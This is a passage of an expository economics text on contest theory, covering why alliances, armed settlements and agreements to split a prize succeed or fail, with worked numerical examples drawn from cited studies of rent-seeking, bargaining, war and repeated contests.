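A merged firm chooses one level of effort and keeps the whole prize if it wins. Allies usually choose their efforts separately and have to share the prize afterwards. This weakens them, because each ally fights for only part of the prize and can leave some of the effort to its partner. Bloch (2010), in *Endogenous formation of alliances in conflicts*, surveys models of three rivals and reports that two rivals gain nothing from allying against the third unless the alliance makes their efforts more effective. Economists call this lack of gain the paradox of alliance formation.

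The table shows what happens when two of three equal rivals cooperate in different ways, with a prize of 100 and r = 1.

| What the two partners do | Expected gain of each partner | Expected gain of the third rival |
|---|---|---|
| Compete separately | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| Merge completely | 12.5 | 25 |
| Ally and split the prize equally | 11.1 | 44.4 |
| Ally and then fight each other for the prize | 3 | 64 |

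The allies who will split the prize do no better than if they had not formed an alliance. Those who expect to fight each other afterwards do much worse, because winning the first contest only admits them to a second one, in which their efforts will use up half the value of the prize. Each therefore makes little effort in the first contest, and the third rival wins it 80 percent of the time.

Other researchers have studied what may make alliances worthwhile. Konishi and Pan (2021), in *Endogenous Alliances in Survival Contests*, cite Esteban and Sákovics's 2003 result that no alliance forms among three rivals for an indivisible prize if allies' efforts are perfect substitutes. They find that alliances can form if the allies' efforts complement each other moderately, but not too strongly. Dollinger (2024), in *Alliances and Technological Partnerships in Contests*, finds that no alliance is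 stable unless the partners can also cooperate on technology that lowers the cost of effort. In a model by Lee and Jindapon (2024), a firm with advanced technology can license it to competitors before a research contest for a fixed fee plus a payment that depends on the outcome, and some of the firms always form a licensing coalition. Partial deals of this kind change how well the partners compete, whereas an ordinary alliance only divides the same prize among more people.

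Garfinkel (2002) reaches a more favourable conclusion about alliances without any such advantage. In this model, the winning allies use the prize in joint production and then fight over the product. Stable alliances still form under reasonable conditions because free riding reduces the conflict between alliances. Free riding weakens an alliance against a single determined rival, but everyone spends less effort if the other rivals are in alliances too.

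For example, when four equal rivals form two pairs that would each split the prize equally, each member expects to gain 18.75, three times what it would get if all four competed alone. Even if the winning pair will fight over the prize, each member expects 9.4. With equal splits, a firm could still do better by leaving its partner if the other pair stays together. That pair's members would have too little to gain from competing against two independent rivals and would drop out, so the firm that left and its former partner would each expect 25. If the other pair breaks up as well, each firm expects only 6.25. Even two peaceful pairs spend 25 competing with each other, which an agreement among all four would save.

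## Agreeing before the effort is spent or after it

Rivals who agree before a contest can save everything it would have cost them. Once they have spent their effort, a deal can save only the costs still to come. Two firms that have each spent 25 lobbying for a licence worth 100 have an even chance of winning it, and that chance is worth 50 to each firm. If they now agree to share the licence equally, each firm's share is also worth 50. The deal removes the risk but saves nothing, because the firms have already paid the lobbyists.

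War, unlike lobbying, destroys part of the prize. Suppose that two equal states want a territory worth 100, that a war would leave only 60 of its value, and that r = 1. They are competing for a prize of 60, so each spends 15 on arms and expects a net gain of 15. Before they arm, both would accept any split that gives each between 15 and 85. After they arm, they cannot recover the money, so war is worth 30 to each and both would accept only splits that give each between 30 and 70. The bargaining range narrows from 70 to 40, and the remaining 40 equals the value the war would destroy.

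A deal that rivals make after spending their effort is an armed settlement. It saves less effort than an agreement made before the contest, and expecting one can lead rivals to spend more. For example, a state that expects to negotiate has a reason to arm first, because it can demand more if it is strong.

### Arming in order to bargain

In Skaperdas's *Bargaining versus Fighting*, two sides first choose how much to spend on arms, and then each chooses whether to fight or negotiate. War follows if either chooses to fight. If both negotiate, they divide the prize. They always arm before they negotiate because they cannot make a binding agreement about arms.

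How much they arm depends on how they expect to divide the prize. The division gives a weight g to relative strength and the rest of the weight to an equal split. If p is side A's chance of winning a war, A's share of the prize is

g × p + (1 − g) / 2

With g = 1, the shares match the odds of war. With g = 0, each side gets half, however strong it is.

When r = 1, an extra unit of arms raises A's chance of winning by p × (1 − p) / x, as in any Tullock contest, and this raises the value of A's share by g × V × p × (1 − p) / x. Two equal sides each have p = 1/2 and stop arming when the extra unit brings in exactly what it costs. This gives

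arms of each side if they expect to settle = g × V / 4

what each side keeps after paying for its arms = (2 − g) × V / 4

If both sides expect to fight, and war leaves a fraction f of a prize worth V, each side spends f × V / 4 on arms and expects a net gain of the same amount. The table uses V = 100 and f = 0.6.

| What the sides expect | Arms of each | What each keeps | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
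| War | 15 | 15 | 70 |
| Settlement by relative strength (g = 1) | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Settlement with g = 0.6 | 15 | 35 | 30 |
| Settlement by equal split (g = 0) | 0 | 50 | 0 |

With g = 1, the two sides arm more heavily than they would for a war, because they are competing for shares of the full 100 rather than the 60 that a war would leave. They are still better off than if they fought, since the extra 20 they spend on arms is less than the 40 that war would destroy. Settling is worse for them than war only if g is greater than 2 − f, which is 1.4 in this example. At g = 1.4, a side with a 60 percent chance of winning a war would get 64 percent of the prize, and Skaperdas considers such a heavy weight abnormal.

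The weight of 0.6 follows from a common way of bargaining, in which the two sides split the gain from avoiding war equally. A can expect 60 × p from a war, and peace saves 40, so A gets 60 × p + 20, which is the division rule with g = 0.6. Under this kind of bargaining g always equals f, so the more destructive a war would be, the less the two sides spend on arms before settling. If war would leave only 20 of the prize, each side would spend 5 on arms and keep 45. If war destroyed nothing, each would spend 25 and keep 25, as in the lobbying contest.

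Skaperdas also interprets g as the probability that strength will decide the division. If two litigants think there is an even chance that a mediator will split the disputed sum in half, g is 0.5, and each spends 12.5 preparing its case instead of the 25 it would spend if only the strength of the cases counted.

The equal split saves the most, but it is fragile when war leaves more than half of the prize. If neither side has arms, a side that secretly buys a few can almost certainly win a war and take the remaining 60, more than its agreed 50. If war left less than 50, even a certain victory would be worth less than the equal split.

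These results bear on a dispute in international relations between realists, who hold that military power largely determines how states fare, and constructivists, who stress the social and cultural norms that states share. Skaperdas argues that the two views are compatible. In every settlement in the table, the two sides are equally strong and each receives half the prize. But their spending on arms ranges from 0 to 25 each, depending on which division they regard as normal, so norms matter even to states that care only about their own gain.

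### Which bargaining rule wastes least

Economists have proposed several rules for dividing the gain from an agreement. Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002), in *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, compare three of them in a model where two sides first divide their resources between guns and production, then bargain over land. Each side's first units of land are the most productive, so both sides prefer dividing the land to fighting for all of it, even if a war would destroy nothing.

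The rules differ in how much they reward a side for arming. Suppose 100 units of land are in dispute and each side values the land it gets at ten times the square root of the amount. All the land is then worth 100 to a side, and half of it about 71. If the sides are equally strong, all three rules give each of them 50 units. If one side buys more arms and raises its chance of winning to 60 percent, war is worth 60 to it and 40 to the other side, and the three rules divide the land differently.

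| Rule | What the two sides have in common | Land for the stronger side |
|---|---|---|
| Split the surplus | The same gain over their threat points | 64 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | The same fraction of the most they could have gained | 61 |
| Equal sacrifice | The same shortfall from the best they could have hoped for | 58 |

Each side can hope for at most all the land except the minimum the other would accept instead of fighting. The weaker side would accept 16 of the 100 units, so the stronger side can hope for at most 84. The stronger side would accept 36, so the weaker side can hope for at most 64.

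The extra arms win the stronger side 14 units of land under the rule of splitting the surplus but only 8 under equal sacrifice. This is because arms directly strengthen a side's claim when the surplus is split, but under equal sacrifice they help only indirectly, by reducing the most that the rival can hope for. Anbarci and colleagues prove that two equal sides therefore arm most when they split the surplus and least under equal sacrifice, with the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule in between. Since each side gets half the land under all three rules, both are best off under equal sacrifice.

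This ranking depends on diminishing returns to land. If the prize is money and both sides are risk-neutral, the three rules lead to the same division, so none saves more than another. The ranking can also fail if the two sides are unequal, but in Anbarci and colleagues' numerical examples the inequality had to be substantial. Even then, neither splitting the surplus nor the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule was ever best for both sides.

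Anbarci and colleagues use the result to explain why diplomats and strike negotiators often condemn threats while their side prepares to carry out its own. If these statements help maintain a norm that threats should count for little in negotiations, they save both sides money, even though they may look hypocritical.

Trade can lower arming further. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2017), in *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource*, model two countries that can trade with each other only if they settle. Each starts with the same amount of a resource, spends some of it on arms, and puts the rest into a common pool that they then divide or fight over. Suppose that each starts with 100 and that trade makes an equally divided pool worth 50% more. If they expect war, each spends 50 on arms and consumes 50 on average. If they expect to split the surplus, each spends 40 and consumes 90. Trade makes the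 resource more valuable in peaceful use, so a country gives up more with each unit it spends on arms.

If trade at least doubles the value of an equally divided pool, neither country arms under the equal-sacrifice rule. Each would then rather have half the pool and a trading partner than the whole pool and nobody to trade with, so the best it can hope for no longer depends on how well armed the other is. Splitting the surplus can also lead to an unarmed peace when trade makes the pool two to four times as valuable, but the countries may get stuck in an armed peace instead. They always buy some arms under the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their threat points.

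### When war costs less than an armed settlement

In Skaperdas's model, a war destroys the same fraction of the prize whether the two sides have many weapons or few. Chang and Luo (2011), in *War or Settlement*, assume instead that the damage grows at an increasing rate with the number of weapons. They find that two equal sides then always arm more heavily when they expect to settle than when they expect to fight. A side that plans to fight holds back because its own weapons would destroy part of what it hopes to win. A side that plans to settle has less reason to hold back, since nobody will use the weapons.

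In one example, two sides want a prize of 100. War destroys 4 of it if their combined arms are no more than 30, and every unit of arms beyond 30 destroys another 2. If they expect to fight, each spends 15 on arms, because spending more would cause too much destruction. The war leaves 96, and each side keeps 33 on average after paying for its arms. If they expect to settle by splitting the surplus, each spends 19.5 and keeps 30.5. Both prefer war because it destroys only 4, while settling adds 9 to their combined spending on arms. Chang and Luo show that this happens whenever the total destruction is smaller than the extra spending on arms under a settlement.

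But once both sides have spent 15 on arms, they would do better to split the prize equally, which gives each 50, than to fight, which gives each 48 on average. Chang and Luo rule out this switch by assuming that each side arms for its preferred course and sticks to it. If the two sides could bind themselves that firmly, they could also agree to spend 15 each and then divide the prize, which would leave each with 35. Their result therefore shows that an armed settlement can be worse than a limited war, while an agreement that also limits arms is better than either.

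Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2018), in *Problems of Commitment in Arming and War*, model a conflict between a richer and a poorer side in which war damages the loser's goods more than the winner's. If the two sides arm first and then choose between war and peace, both prefer peace. If they can commit to war or peace before arming, the poorer side still prefers peace, but the richer one may prefer war. Because the poorer side contributes little to the prize, war damages less of what the richer side hopes to win. War also gives the poorer side less reason to arm.

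A richer side that prefers war may therefore try to sabotage the talks before they start. The poorer side can sometimes prevent this by giving some of its own resources to the richer side in advance. The gift makes the two sides more unequal but can make peace more attractive to the richer one.

### One decisive war or permanent arming

Garfinkel and Skaperdas argued in 2000 that even when settling is better than fighting today, the two sides may have to arm again tomorrow to settle again. A decisive war costs more at first but may end the need for arms. According to Chang and Luo, war could not happen in Garfinkel and Skaperdas's model if there was only one period, but it could if there were two and the winner of the first gained a lasting advantage.

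Skaperdas extends the argument to an unlimited number of periods. A territory yields V in every period. If the two sides fight, the winner receives f × V in every period from then on, the loser receives nothing, and neither side needs to arm again. If they settle, they divide the full V for one period and must arm and bargain again in the next.

Let d be the discount factor, the value today of 1 received in the next period. A patient side has a d close to 1. If the two sides split the surplus each time, each spends

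f × V / (4 × (1 − d))

on arms in every period of peace. This can be a large amount, because arms that could win the territory forever also strengthen a side's position in negotiations over a single period's income. The two sides would spend the same amount once in preparation for a war, so the first round of arming does not affect the choice. Skaperdas compares what each side can expect after that round and finds that both prefer war if

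f / (1 − d) > 2 × (1 − f) / d

With f = 0.6 and d = 0.6, the left side is 1.5 and the right side is about 1.33, so the contestants fight. The table shows the outcome at other levels of patience when V = 100 and f = 0.6.

| Discount factor (d) | Arms of each, per period of peace | Left of each side's 50 | Value of peace after arming | Value of war after arming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 | 20 | 70 | 60 |
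| 0.6 | 37.5 | 12.5 | 68.8 | 75 |
| 0.7 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 100 |

The two sides switch from peace to war when d, which measures their patience, passes about 0.57. At 0.7, each side spends its entire income from the territory on arms, and above 0.7, each side loses money in every period of an armed peace.

The direction of this effect is more believable than its size. If the two sides bargain once a year and the interest rate is 5 percent, d is about 0.95. Each would then spend about 300 a year on arms to defend its share of a territory that yields 100, and both would prefer war unless it permanently destroyed more than about nine-tenths of the territory's value. Real states spend far less. The cost of peace is too high in the model because it assumes arms last only one period, and the benefit of war is too high because it assumes a single victory is final.

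Economists usually expect patience to help people cooperate, because a patient person cares more about being punished later for cheating today. This reasoning does not apply if the loser of a war can never fight again and so cannot punish the winner. Skaperdas adds that the usual argument shows only that cooperation is possible, and that rivals need some trust in each other to achieve it.

McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, tested the effect of patience in a laboratory. Participants chose between a certain payoff from settling and a risky conflict that destroyed part of the prize. After each round, the game continued with a fixed probability, and a higher probability made the future more important. Participants chose conflict more often when the future mattered more, especially compared with a one-round game. The result supports the idea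 that people will accept losses to remove a rival for good, but the underlying model fixes the cost of arms, so the experiment did not test how much people would choose to arm.

Heavier arms also make war more destructive, which can offset the cost of keeping them. In *The Costs of Conflict*, Smith, Houser and colleagues object that in models like Skaperdas's, a fight with fists destroys as much as one with tanks and missiles. They ran a similar experiment in which participants first chose their arms. Cooperation was nearly a third higher when the damage from conflict depended on those arms than when it did not. Participants also cooperated more when arms were cheap and they bought more of them. In Chang and Luo's model, the sides may prefer war because they arm lightly for it when weapons are dangerous to use, whereas in this experiment, people who already had many such weapons were more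 reluctant to fight.

Skaperdas uses the long-run argument to explain why some wars go on after both sides have learned how strong the other is. European leaders in 1914 may have misjudged their rivals, but the First World War continued after trench warfare had made the stalemate obvious. Civil wars last more than seven years on average, long enough for the fighting to reveal each side's strength. Skaperdas suggests hope of lasting dominance as a further explanation for the continued fighting, alongside others such as hatred and obstinacy. The argument also applies to lawsuits, since a litigant who wins in court may secure its property for years and discourage others from suing merely to extract a settlement.

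*Trade Interdependence, Arming and the Choice between War and Peace* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2025) adds trade to the long-run choice between war and peace in a two-period model. If war is destructive enough, peace is stable however resources are divided between the two countries and however little they gain from trade. When war is only moderately destructive, large gains from trade can still make peace stable, and if the countries are similar enough, they may not arm at all.

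When countries must arm before every negotiation, equality can make peace too expensive to keep. Equal countries arm more heavily against each other, so each can save more by eliminating its rival. If wars are moderately destructive and gains from trade are smaller, armed peace may be stable only if the countries are sufficiently unequal. Equality instead makes peace easier in the model by Kimbrough and colleagues, where rivals can agree to a coin toss before they spend anything.

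## Why an agreement to split may not hold

An agreement to split the prize saves effort only if the rivals keep their promises not to race for it and whoever receives it keeps the promise to share. Suppose firms A and B agree that only A will apply for a licence worth 100 and that A will pay B 50. If A pays in advance, B can take the money and apply anyway. If A pays only after officials have issued the licence, A can keep the whole 100. Which firm has to trust the other therefore depends on when A pays.

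Two equal, risk-neutral firms would need only one promise, either not to lobby or to split the prize, if they could be sure it would be kept. If neither could lobby, officials would have no reason to prefer either, so each firm would have an even chance of winning, worth 50. If the winner were certain to hand over half, winning would be worth no more than losing, so neither firm would lobby. But a firm can gain by breaking either promise.

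### The promise not to race

Under Tullock's formula, it is not an equilibrium for both firms to spend nothing, because a firm that spends any amount is certain to beat a rival that spends nothing. If neither firm spends, each can expect 50, but if one spends 1, it wins the prize of 100 and is left with 99.

A firm that suspects its rival will break the agreement has reason to break it too. With r = 1, a firm that expects its rival to spend 1 does best to spend 9. If it expects 9, it does best to spend 21, and if it expects 21, it does best to spend almost 25, which is the equilibrium of the open contest.

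The firms could instead allow each other a small effort. Suppose that each pledges to spend no more than c. A cheat that expects the other firm to keep its pledge does best to spend

√(V × c) − c

and can then expect to gain

(√V − √c)²

as Brookins, Ryvkin and Smyth (2018) show in *Indefinitely Repeated Contests*. If both firms pledge 5 and the prize is 100, keeping the pledge is worth 50 − 5 = 45. The best cheat spends about 17 and nets about 60. The firm that kept its word is left with about 17, less than the 25 it could have expected from open competition.

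Cheating on such a pledge is more profitable in more decisive contests. At r = 2, a player who cheats on a pledge of 5 does best by spending about 16, which nets 75. In an all-pay auction, spending a penny more than 5 nets almost 95. In Hirshleifer's peaceful equilibrium, players hold back without a promise because a small effort barely changes the odds.

### The promise to share

A firm that has won the licence and owes its rival 50 keeps 50 if it pays and 100 if it doesn't. If the licence is permanent, the rival has nothing left to threaten the winner with. Both firms can foresee this before the contest, so a promise to share does not by itself stop them from lobbying.

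If the rivals only partly believe a promise to split the prize, they spend less but don't stop spending. If each thinks the winner will hand over half the prize with probability q, the difference between winning and losing shrinks from V to V × (1 − q). With r = 1, each firm spends a quarter of that difference. If q is 0.6 and the prize is 100, each spends 10 instead of 25.

Some rivals cooperate without promising to share the prize. *Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) models three members of an authoritarian regime who divide the spoils of office according to their power. Two of them may join forces to remove the third even though both foresee that they will turn on each other afterwards.

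### When power shifts too fast

Yearly payments can keep the peace between two states while each state's odds of winning a war stay about the same, because a state that stops paying risks an attack. Powell works out how much those odds must change to break such a deal. Suppose that A is weak now and will be stronger next year. To prevent an attack, A must offer B at least as much as B could win by fighting now. But A cannot credibly promise to accept less next year than it could then win by fighting.

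Let T be the present value of all the income from the disputed territory and d the discount factor. Let M_A and M_B be what A and B can expect from a war now, and let M_A′ be what A can expect from a war next year. The most that A can offer B is this year's whole income, plus whatever will be left next year after A has taken M_A′. Together these are worth T − d × M_A′. If this is less than M_B, B attacks. Subtracting M_A from both sides and rearranging gives Powell's condition for war:

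d × M_A′ − M_A > T − (M_A + M_B)

The left side measures how much A's power grows. The right side is the surplus from peace, which is what remains of the total after each party has received as much as it could get by fighting. Bargaining fails when the shift in power is larger than the surplus.

In one example, a territory yields 100 a year and the discount factor is 0.9, so its present value, T, is 1,000. A war would permanently destroy a fifth of that value and give the rest to the winner. A would have a 30 percent chance of winning a war now, so A's expected payoff from war is 240 and B's is 560. The surplus from peace is 200.

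| A's chance of winning next year | Growth in A's power | Most that A can offer B now | Can A buy off B, who expects 560 from war? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −24 | 784 | Yes |
| 50% | 120 | 640 | Yes |
| 60% | 192 | 568 | Yes, barely |
| 70% | 264 | 496 | No |

If A's chance of winning rose from 30 to 70 percent by 10 points a year, the condition for war would not hold in any year. The risk of war therefore depends on the speed of the change as well as its size.

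When both sides are very patient, war follows if A's chance of winning rises by more than the fraction of the value that war destroys, divided by the fraction that survives. If war destroys a tenth of the value, a rise of just over 11 percentage points is enough. If it destroys a fifth, the rise must exceed 25 points. If it destroys half or more, no rise is large enough.

Powell shows that the same condition applies when striking first gives an advantage. Suppose two equal states would each win 65 percent of the time if they attacked first, and war destroys a fifth of the prize. Each can expect 52 out of 100 from a surprise attack, so satisfying both would take 104, more than the whole prize. A state that holds back gives its rival the chance to strike first, which amounts to a sudden loss of power. The firm that keeps its pledge while its rival secretly lobbies is in a similar position.

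Concessions can also shift power when the thing conceded is a source of strength. Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia at the time of the Munich crisis and the Golan Heights in 1967. After Hitler occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, Britain learned more about his aims and became more convinced that it could not satisfy him, which made war more likely.

The shift may also take place inside one of the rivals. Suppose that whichever faction governs A must leave a fifth of A's income to the other. The faction now in power has a 40 percent chance of staying there if it settles with B, and a 90 percent chance if it fights B and wins. It can therefore expect 44 percent of whatever A gets in a settlement, but 74 percent of what A gets from a victory. Each rival would win a war half the time, and war destroys a fifth of a prize of 100. The governing faction's expected payoff from war is 29.6, so it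 will not settle unless A gets more than 67. B can expect 40 from fighting, so it will not concede more than 60. They fight, although A as a whole would gain from any settlement that gave it more than 40.

Powell's condition explains why bargaining fails but not how fighting makes peace possible again. *The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev 2007) points out that 67 of the 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 ended before either side won a total military victory. If a commitment problem caused such a war, something must have solved that problem before the war ended.

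In one model of war, the two sides fight a series of battles with chances to negotiate in between. Each side wants peace as soon as possible, so neither can credibly threaten to fight long enough to deter a surprise attack. Each battle destroys resources and leaves less to gain from the next one, until the threat to go on fighting becomes credible and the two sides can settle. By then, both may be worse off than if they had given up the whole prize at the start.

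### Contests that come round again

When the same rivals meet repeatedly, each can punish the other's cheating by competing in later rounds. Suppose two equal firms compete in every round for a new licence worth V. They agree to spend nothing, and each wins half the time on average. If either cheats, both return to the ordinary contest for good, a rule economists call a grim trigger.

A firm that keeps the deal gains V/2 in every round. A firm that cheats with a token effort gains V once, and V × (2 − r)/4 in every later round. Keeping the deal is at least as good if

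(V / 2) / (1 − d) ≥ V + (d / (1 − d)) × V × (2 − r) / 4

which simplifies to

d ≥ 2 / (2 + r)

The firms can keep this deal only if their discount factor is at least 2/3 at r = 1, or 1/2 at r = 2. At an interest rate of 5 percent a year, money due in eight years is worth 0.68 of its face value today, and money due in ten years is worth 0.61. With r = 1, the deal could therefore hold for a licence that comes up every eight years, but not for one that comes up every ten. The possibility that there is no next round lowers the discount factor further, because the punishment might never come.

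When a contest is repeated, an agreement to split the prize is easier to sustain if the contest is more decisive. If everyone else holds back, a token effort wins the whole prize at any level of decisiveness, r, so the temptation to cheat is always the same. But a return to competition is a harsher punishment when r is higher. With n contestants, the agreement holds only if their discount factor is at least n/(n + r). For r = 1, this is the n/(n + 1) that Brookins and Jindapon (2024) derive in *Collusion in Large Contests*, so ten contestants need a discount factor of at least 0.91.

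Less patient rivals can agree to a less strict pledge. The table gives the discount factor two rivals need when r = 1 and the prize is 100.

| Effort each pledges | Gain from keeping the pledge | Gain from the best cheat | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | almost 100 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 49 | 81 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 45 | 60.3 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 40 | 46.8 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 30 | 30.6 | 0.10 |

Brookins and Jindapon prove that rivals with any positive discount factor can sustain some reduction in effort. With a discount factor of 0.5, for example, two firms can keep a pledge to spend only 3 each, which saves 44 of the 50 they would otherwise spend between them.

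Tullock suspected in 1988 that repeated contests might waste more than single ones. Shaffer and Shogren (2008), in *Infinitely repeated contests*, find that patient rivals are more likely to cooperate, but that additional players, a shrinking prize or unequal ability can end this cooperation. A shrinking prize has the same effect as impatience. If the discount factor d is 0.8 and each prize is a fifth smaller than the last, the rivals behave as if d were 0.64, which is too low to sustain a pledge to spend nothing.

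When rivals differ in ability, the weaker one is hard to keep in the agreement. Suppose that one firm would win the contest 80 percent of the time, so that the firms' threat points are 64 and 4. If they split each prize 80 to 20, the stronger firm needs a discount factor of only 0.56 to keep the agreement. The weaker firm needs 0.83, because it gains 80 by cheating and then loses only 16 a round in punishment. The split that is easiest to sustain gives the weaker firm about 27 and requires a discount factor of 0.76 from both firms.

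A companion note by the same economists, *Repeated Contests* (Shaffer and Shogren, 2008), describes many kinds of repeated contest with a single number, λ, that measures how far the rivals cooperate. Each rival spends (1 − λ) times the usual equilibrium amount. The note supports the view that repetition reduces waste, provided that it brings about cooperation, but λ does not explain what makes rivals cooperate.

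Later work shows that the results depend on how luck enters the contest. *The Role of Noise in Alliance Formation and Collusion in Conflicts* (Boudreau, Sanders and Shunda, 2017) reports that in Shaffer and Shogren's model, the size of the prize makes no difference and more luck (a lower r) makes cooperation harder. *Tacit Collusion in Repeated Contests with Noise* (Boudreau and Shunda, 2015) instead adds a fixed amount to each rival's effort when calculating the odds, so a token effort no longer wins for certain. More luck of this sort makes cooperation easier. With two rivals, a fixed amount of 5 has the same effect on the patience needed as a pledge of 5 each, but nobody has to spend it.

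A larger prize now makes cooperation harder, because the fixed amount becomes small by comparison. With a fixed amount of 1, the discount factor needed for cooperation rises from 0.57 for a prize of 100 to 0.62 for a prize of 400, and it approaches 0.67 for very large prizes. Boudreau and colleagues compare this with the resource curse, the tendency of countries that depend on oil or minerals to suffer more violent conflict. Adding rivals first makes cooperation harder, then easier. With a fixed amount of 0.9 and a prize of 100, two rivals need a discount factor of 0.58 and forty need 0.91. A hundred need only 0.70, because a single cheat gains little against so many rivals.

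Experiments give these models mixed support. In *Indefinitely repeated contests* (2021), pairs of students competed for a prize of 120, with either a 50 or an 80 percent chance of another round. In theory, only the students with the 80 percent chance could sustain zero effort. Students did spend less when they expected more rounds, but the difference shrank as they gained experience. In Brookins and Jindapon's first sessions with groups of four, participants also spent less, by about 11 each, when the chance of another round was higher. *Reputational Concerns in Repeated Rent-Seeking Contests* (Fallucchi and Renner, 2016) finds no evidence of successful collusion. When participants could see only their own earnings, those who kept facing the same opponents were more aggressive than those who did not.

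The threat to punish cheating by fighting forever may not be credible. Once a firm has cheated, both firms would be better off forgiving it and restoring the deal. If both expect forgiveness, neither has much to lose by cheating. Leventoğlu and Slantchev therefore consider only agreements that both sides would have no reason to renegotiate.

### When there is no next round

A grim trigger protects a deal only if the cheat still has something to lose. Suppose that two firms usually compete for prizes of 100, and that a single larger prize now comes up. With r = 1, they can keep a pledge of zero only if the larger prize is worth no more than

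d / (2 × (1 − d))

times the usual one. With d = 0.95, the limit is 9.5 times. These firms could share ordinary licences indefinitely and still race for one worth 1,000.

If the winner can also shut its rival out of all later rounds, the rival can no longer punish it, and no degree of patience is enough to sustain the agreement. Patience can then favour a fight, as in Skaperdas's long-run model of war. In McBride and Skaperdas's example, two sides each spend 30 a round on arms. A fight destroys 30 of a prize of 100 in the first round but ends the need for arms in later rounds. Fighting is the better choice if the chance of another round is above one third.

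### Courts and other enforcers

If the firms will not compete again, a court can still deter cheating with a penalty. The penalty must be at least the gain from cheating divided by the chance that the court will impose it. With r = 1 and a prize of 100, a firm gains 50 by cheating on a pledge to spend nothing. If the victim can prove half of all violations, the penalty must be at least 100. A firm that cheats on a pledge to spend 5 gains about 15, so a penalty of 31 is enough.

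A promise to share the prize is easier to enforce than a promise not to spend on winning it. A court can read a contract under which A owes B 50 and check whether A has paid. Lobbying, research and preparation for a lawsuit are much harder to define and measure. McBride and Skaperdas assume that rivals cannot write long-term contracts on such spending at all. The law may also forbid the deal, in which case no court will enforce it. Many countries, for example, treat an agreement among bidders for a public contract as a crime.

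The enforcer must also remain stronger than the winner. A government can revoke a firm's licence, but no authority can reliably take territory back from a victorious great power. Several losers might enforce a deal by resisting together, but the winner can try to divide them. *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012) studies leaders who take wealth from some people and share part of it with others to buy their support.

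### Inspection

Every punishment depends on finding out who has cheated. Suppose that two firms with r = 1 have pledged to spend nothing, and that inspection is their only way to discover a violation. If each inspection catches a cheat with probability q, the grim trigger holds the deal together when

q ≥ 2 × (1 − d) / d

Inspectors need to catch a cheat only 22 percent of the time in each round when d = 0.9, but every time when d = 2/3. Patient rivals can therefore keep to their agreement with imperfect inspection, as long as inspectors do not accuse anyone who has not cheated.

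Larger groups need more information to sustain an agreement. In *Repeated Games with Many Players*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2021) show that as a group grows, its members behave almost as if there were no future unless they become more patient or the information each round produces about their actions grows roughly in line with their number. With slightly more information than that, auditing everyone at random with equal probability is enough to avoid this.

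In a race for a single prize, inspectors must find any violation of the agreement before someone wins. But a long race can have many rounds, which let rivals respond to each other. Boudreau and Shunda describe models by Yang and by Leininger and Yang in which two rivals take turns either adding to their spending or leaving it unchanged. Both can keep their spending low if each matches the other's increases. This requires increases that are visible and gradual enough to match, so it fails if one rival can win with a single secret effort. The same question of timing arises when outsiders monitor AI developers.

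### Deposits and hostages

Rivals can punish a cheat without a court if each first hands over something valuable. If the firms pledge to spend nothing, each would have to deposit 50 with a neutral party, which would give it to the other firm if the depositor cheated. A deposit can also secure the promise to share the prize, if the neutral party uses the winner's deposit to pay the loser.

A small deposit reduces spending in proportion to its size. Suppose each firm owns only 30 and deposits all of it. The winner forfeits 30 to the loser, leaving the winner with 70 and the loser with 30. The difference between winning and losing is 40 instead of 100, so with r = 1 each firm spends 10 instead of 25. If the prize is worth many times what the rivals own, even depositing all of it barely reduces their spending.

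Whoever holds a deposit that secures the agreement may steal it. Rulers once exchanged relatives as hostages, which partly solved this problem because hostages were worth much more to their own family than to the family holding them. Neither a hostage nor a deposit restrains a winner that becomes strong enough to take it back.

### Owning part of the rival

Two firms can also exchange shares. If the owners of each firm give the owners of the other a fraction s of their shares, each group receives that fraction of the other firm's profit. With r = 1, each firm then spends

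V × (1 − 2s) / (4 × (1 − s))

if it acts in the interest of its original owners. For a prize of 100, exchanging a tenth of the shares lowers each firm's effort from 25 to 22. Exchanging a quarter lowers it to 17, and exchanging half lowers it to zero, because both groups then own the same thing.

Rival firms can split the prize by exchanging shares before the contest. They do not have to promise not to race, and the winner does not have to decide to pay, because the loser's owners already hold part of the winner. The arrangement still depends on courts that protect shareholders and on the prize showing up as profit. The winner's managers may be able to hide profit, issue new shares to dilute the old ones, or use the prize for influence that pays no dividend. Competition authorities may also treat a large exchange of shares as a merger, and states have no shares to exchange.

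### Small steps

Where nobody can enforce a large promise, rivals can divide it into small ones. If A pays B in ten instalments of 5, and B gives up a tenth of its claim each time, neither loses much if the other stops. But if the last instalment is fixed in advance, either side can cheat on it without losing later ones. If both expect cheating at the last step, they have less reason to keep the agreement at the one before.

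Repeated payments with no fixed end avoid this difficulty. In Amegashie's *Incomplete Property Rights and Overinvestment*, an owner without legal protection keeps paying a challenger not to fight for the asset. The arrangement can last if the two deal with each other indefinitely and the challenger has some say over the size of the payments.

Dividing a prize in small steps works only if no step shifts the balance of power too much. Powell recounts Fearon's result that two states bargaining over territory never fight if each small concession changes their chances of winning a war only slightly. Conceding a mountain pass or a river crossing can lead to war because whoever gains it becomes much stronger at once. Powell finds that the jump in the chance of winning must be fairly large to cause a war, at least 25 percentage points if war destroys a fifth of the territory's value.

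Such a jump can arise during disarmament. Suppose that two patient states have 100 missiles each, that their odds in a war follow Tullock's formula with r = 1, and that war would destroy a fifth of the prize. They take turns destroying one missile at a time. When the first state goes from 100 missiles to 99, the other's chance of winning rises from 50 to 50.3 percent. When each has two left and the first destroys one, the other's chance rises from 50 to 67 percent, which is still too little to justify an attack. But when each has one left and the first destroys it, the other's chance jumps to 100 percent. The two states can therefore safely disarm down to one missile each, but neither will destroy its last one.

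## Experiments and tournament deals in which rivals could settle first

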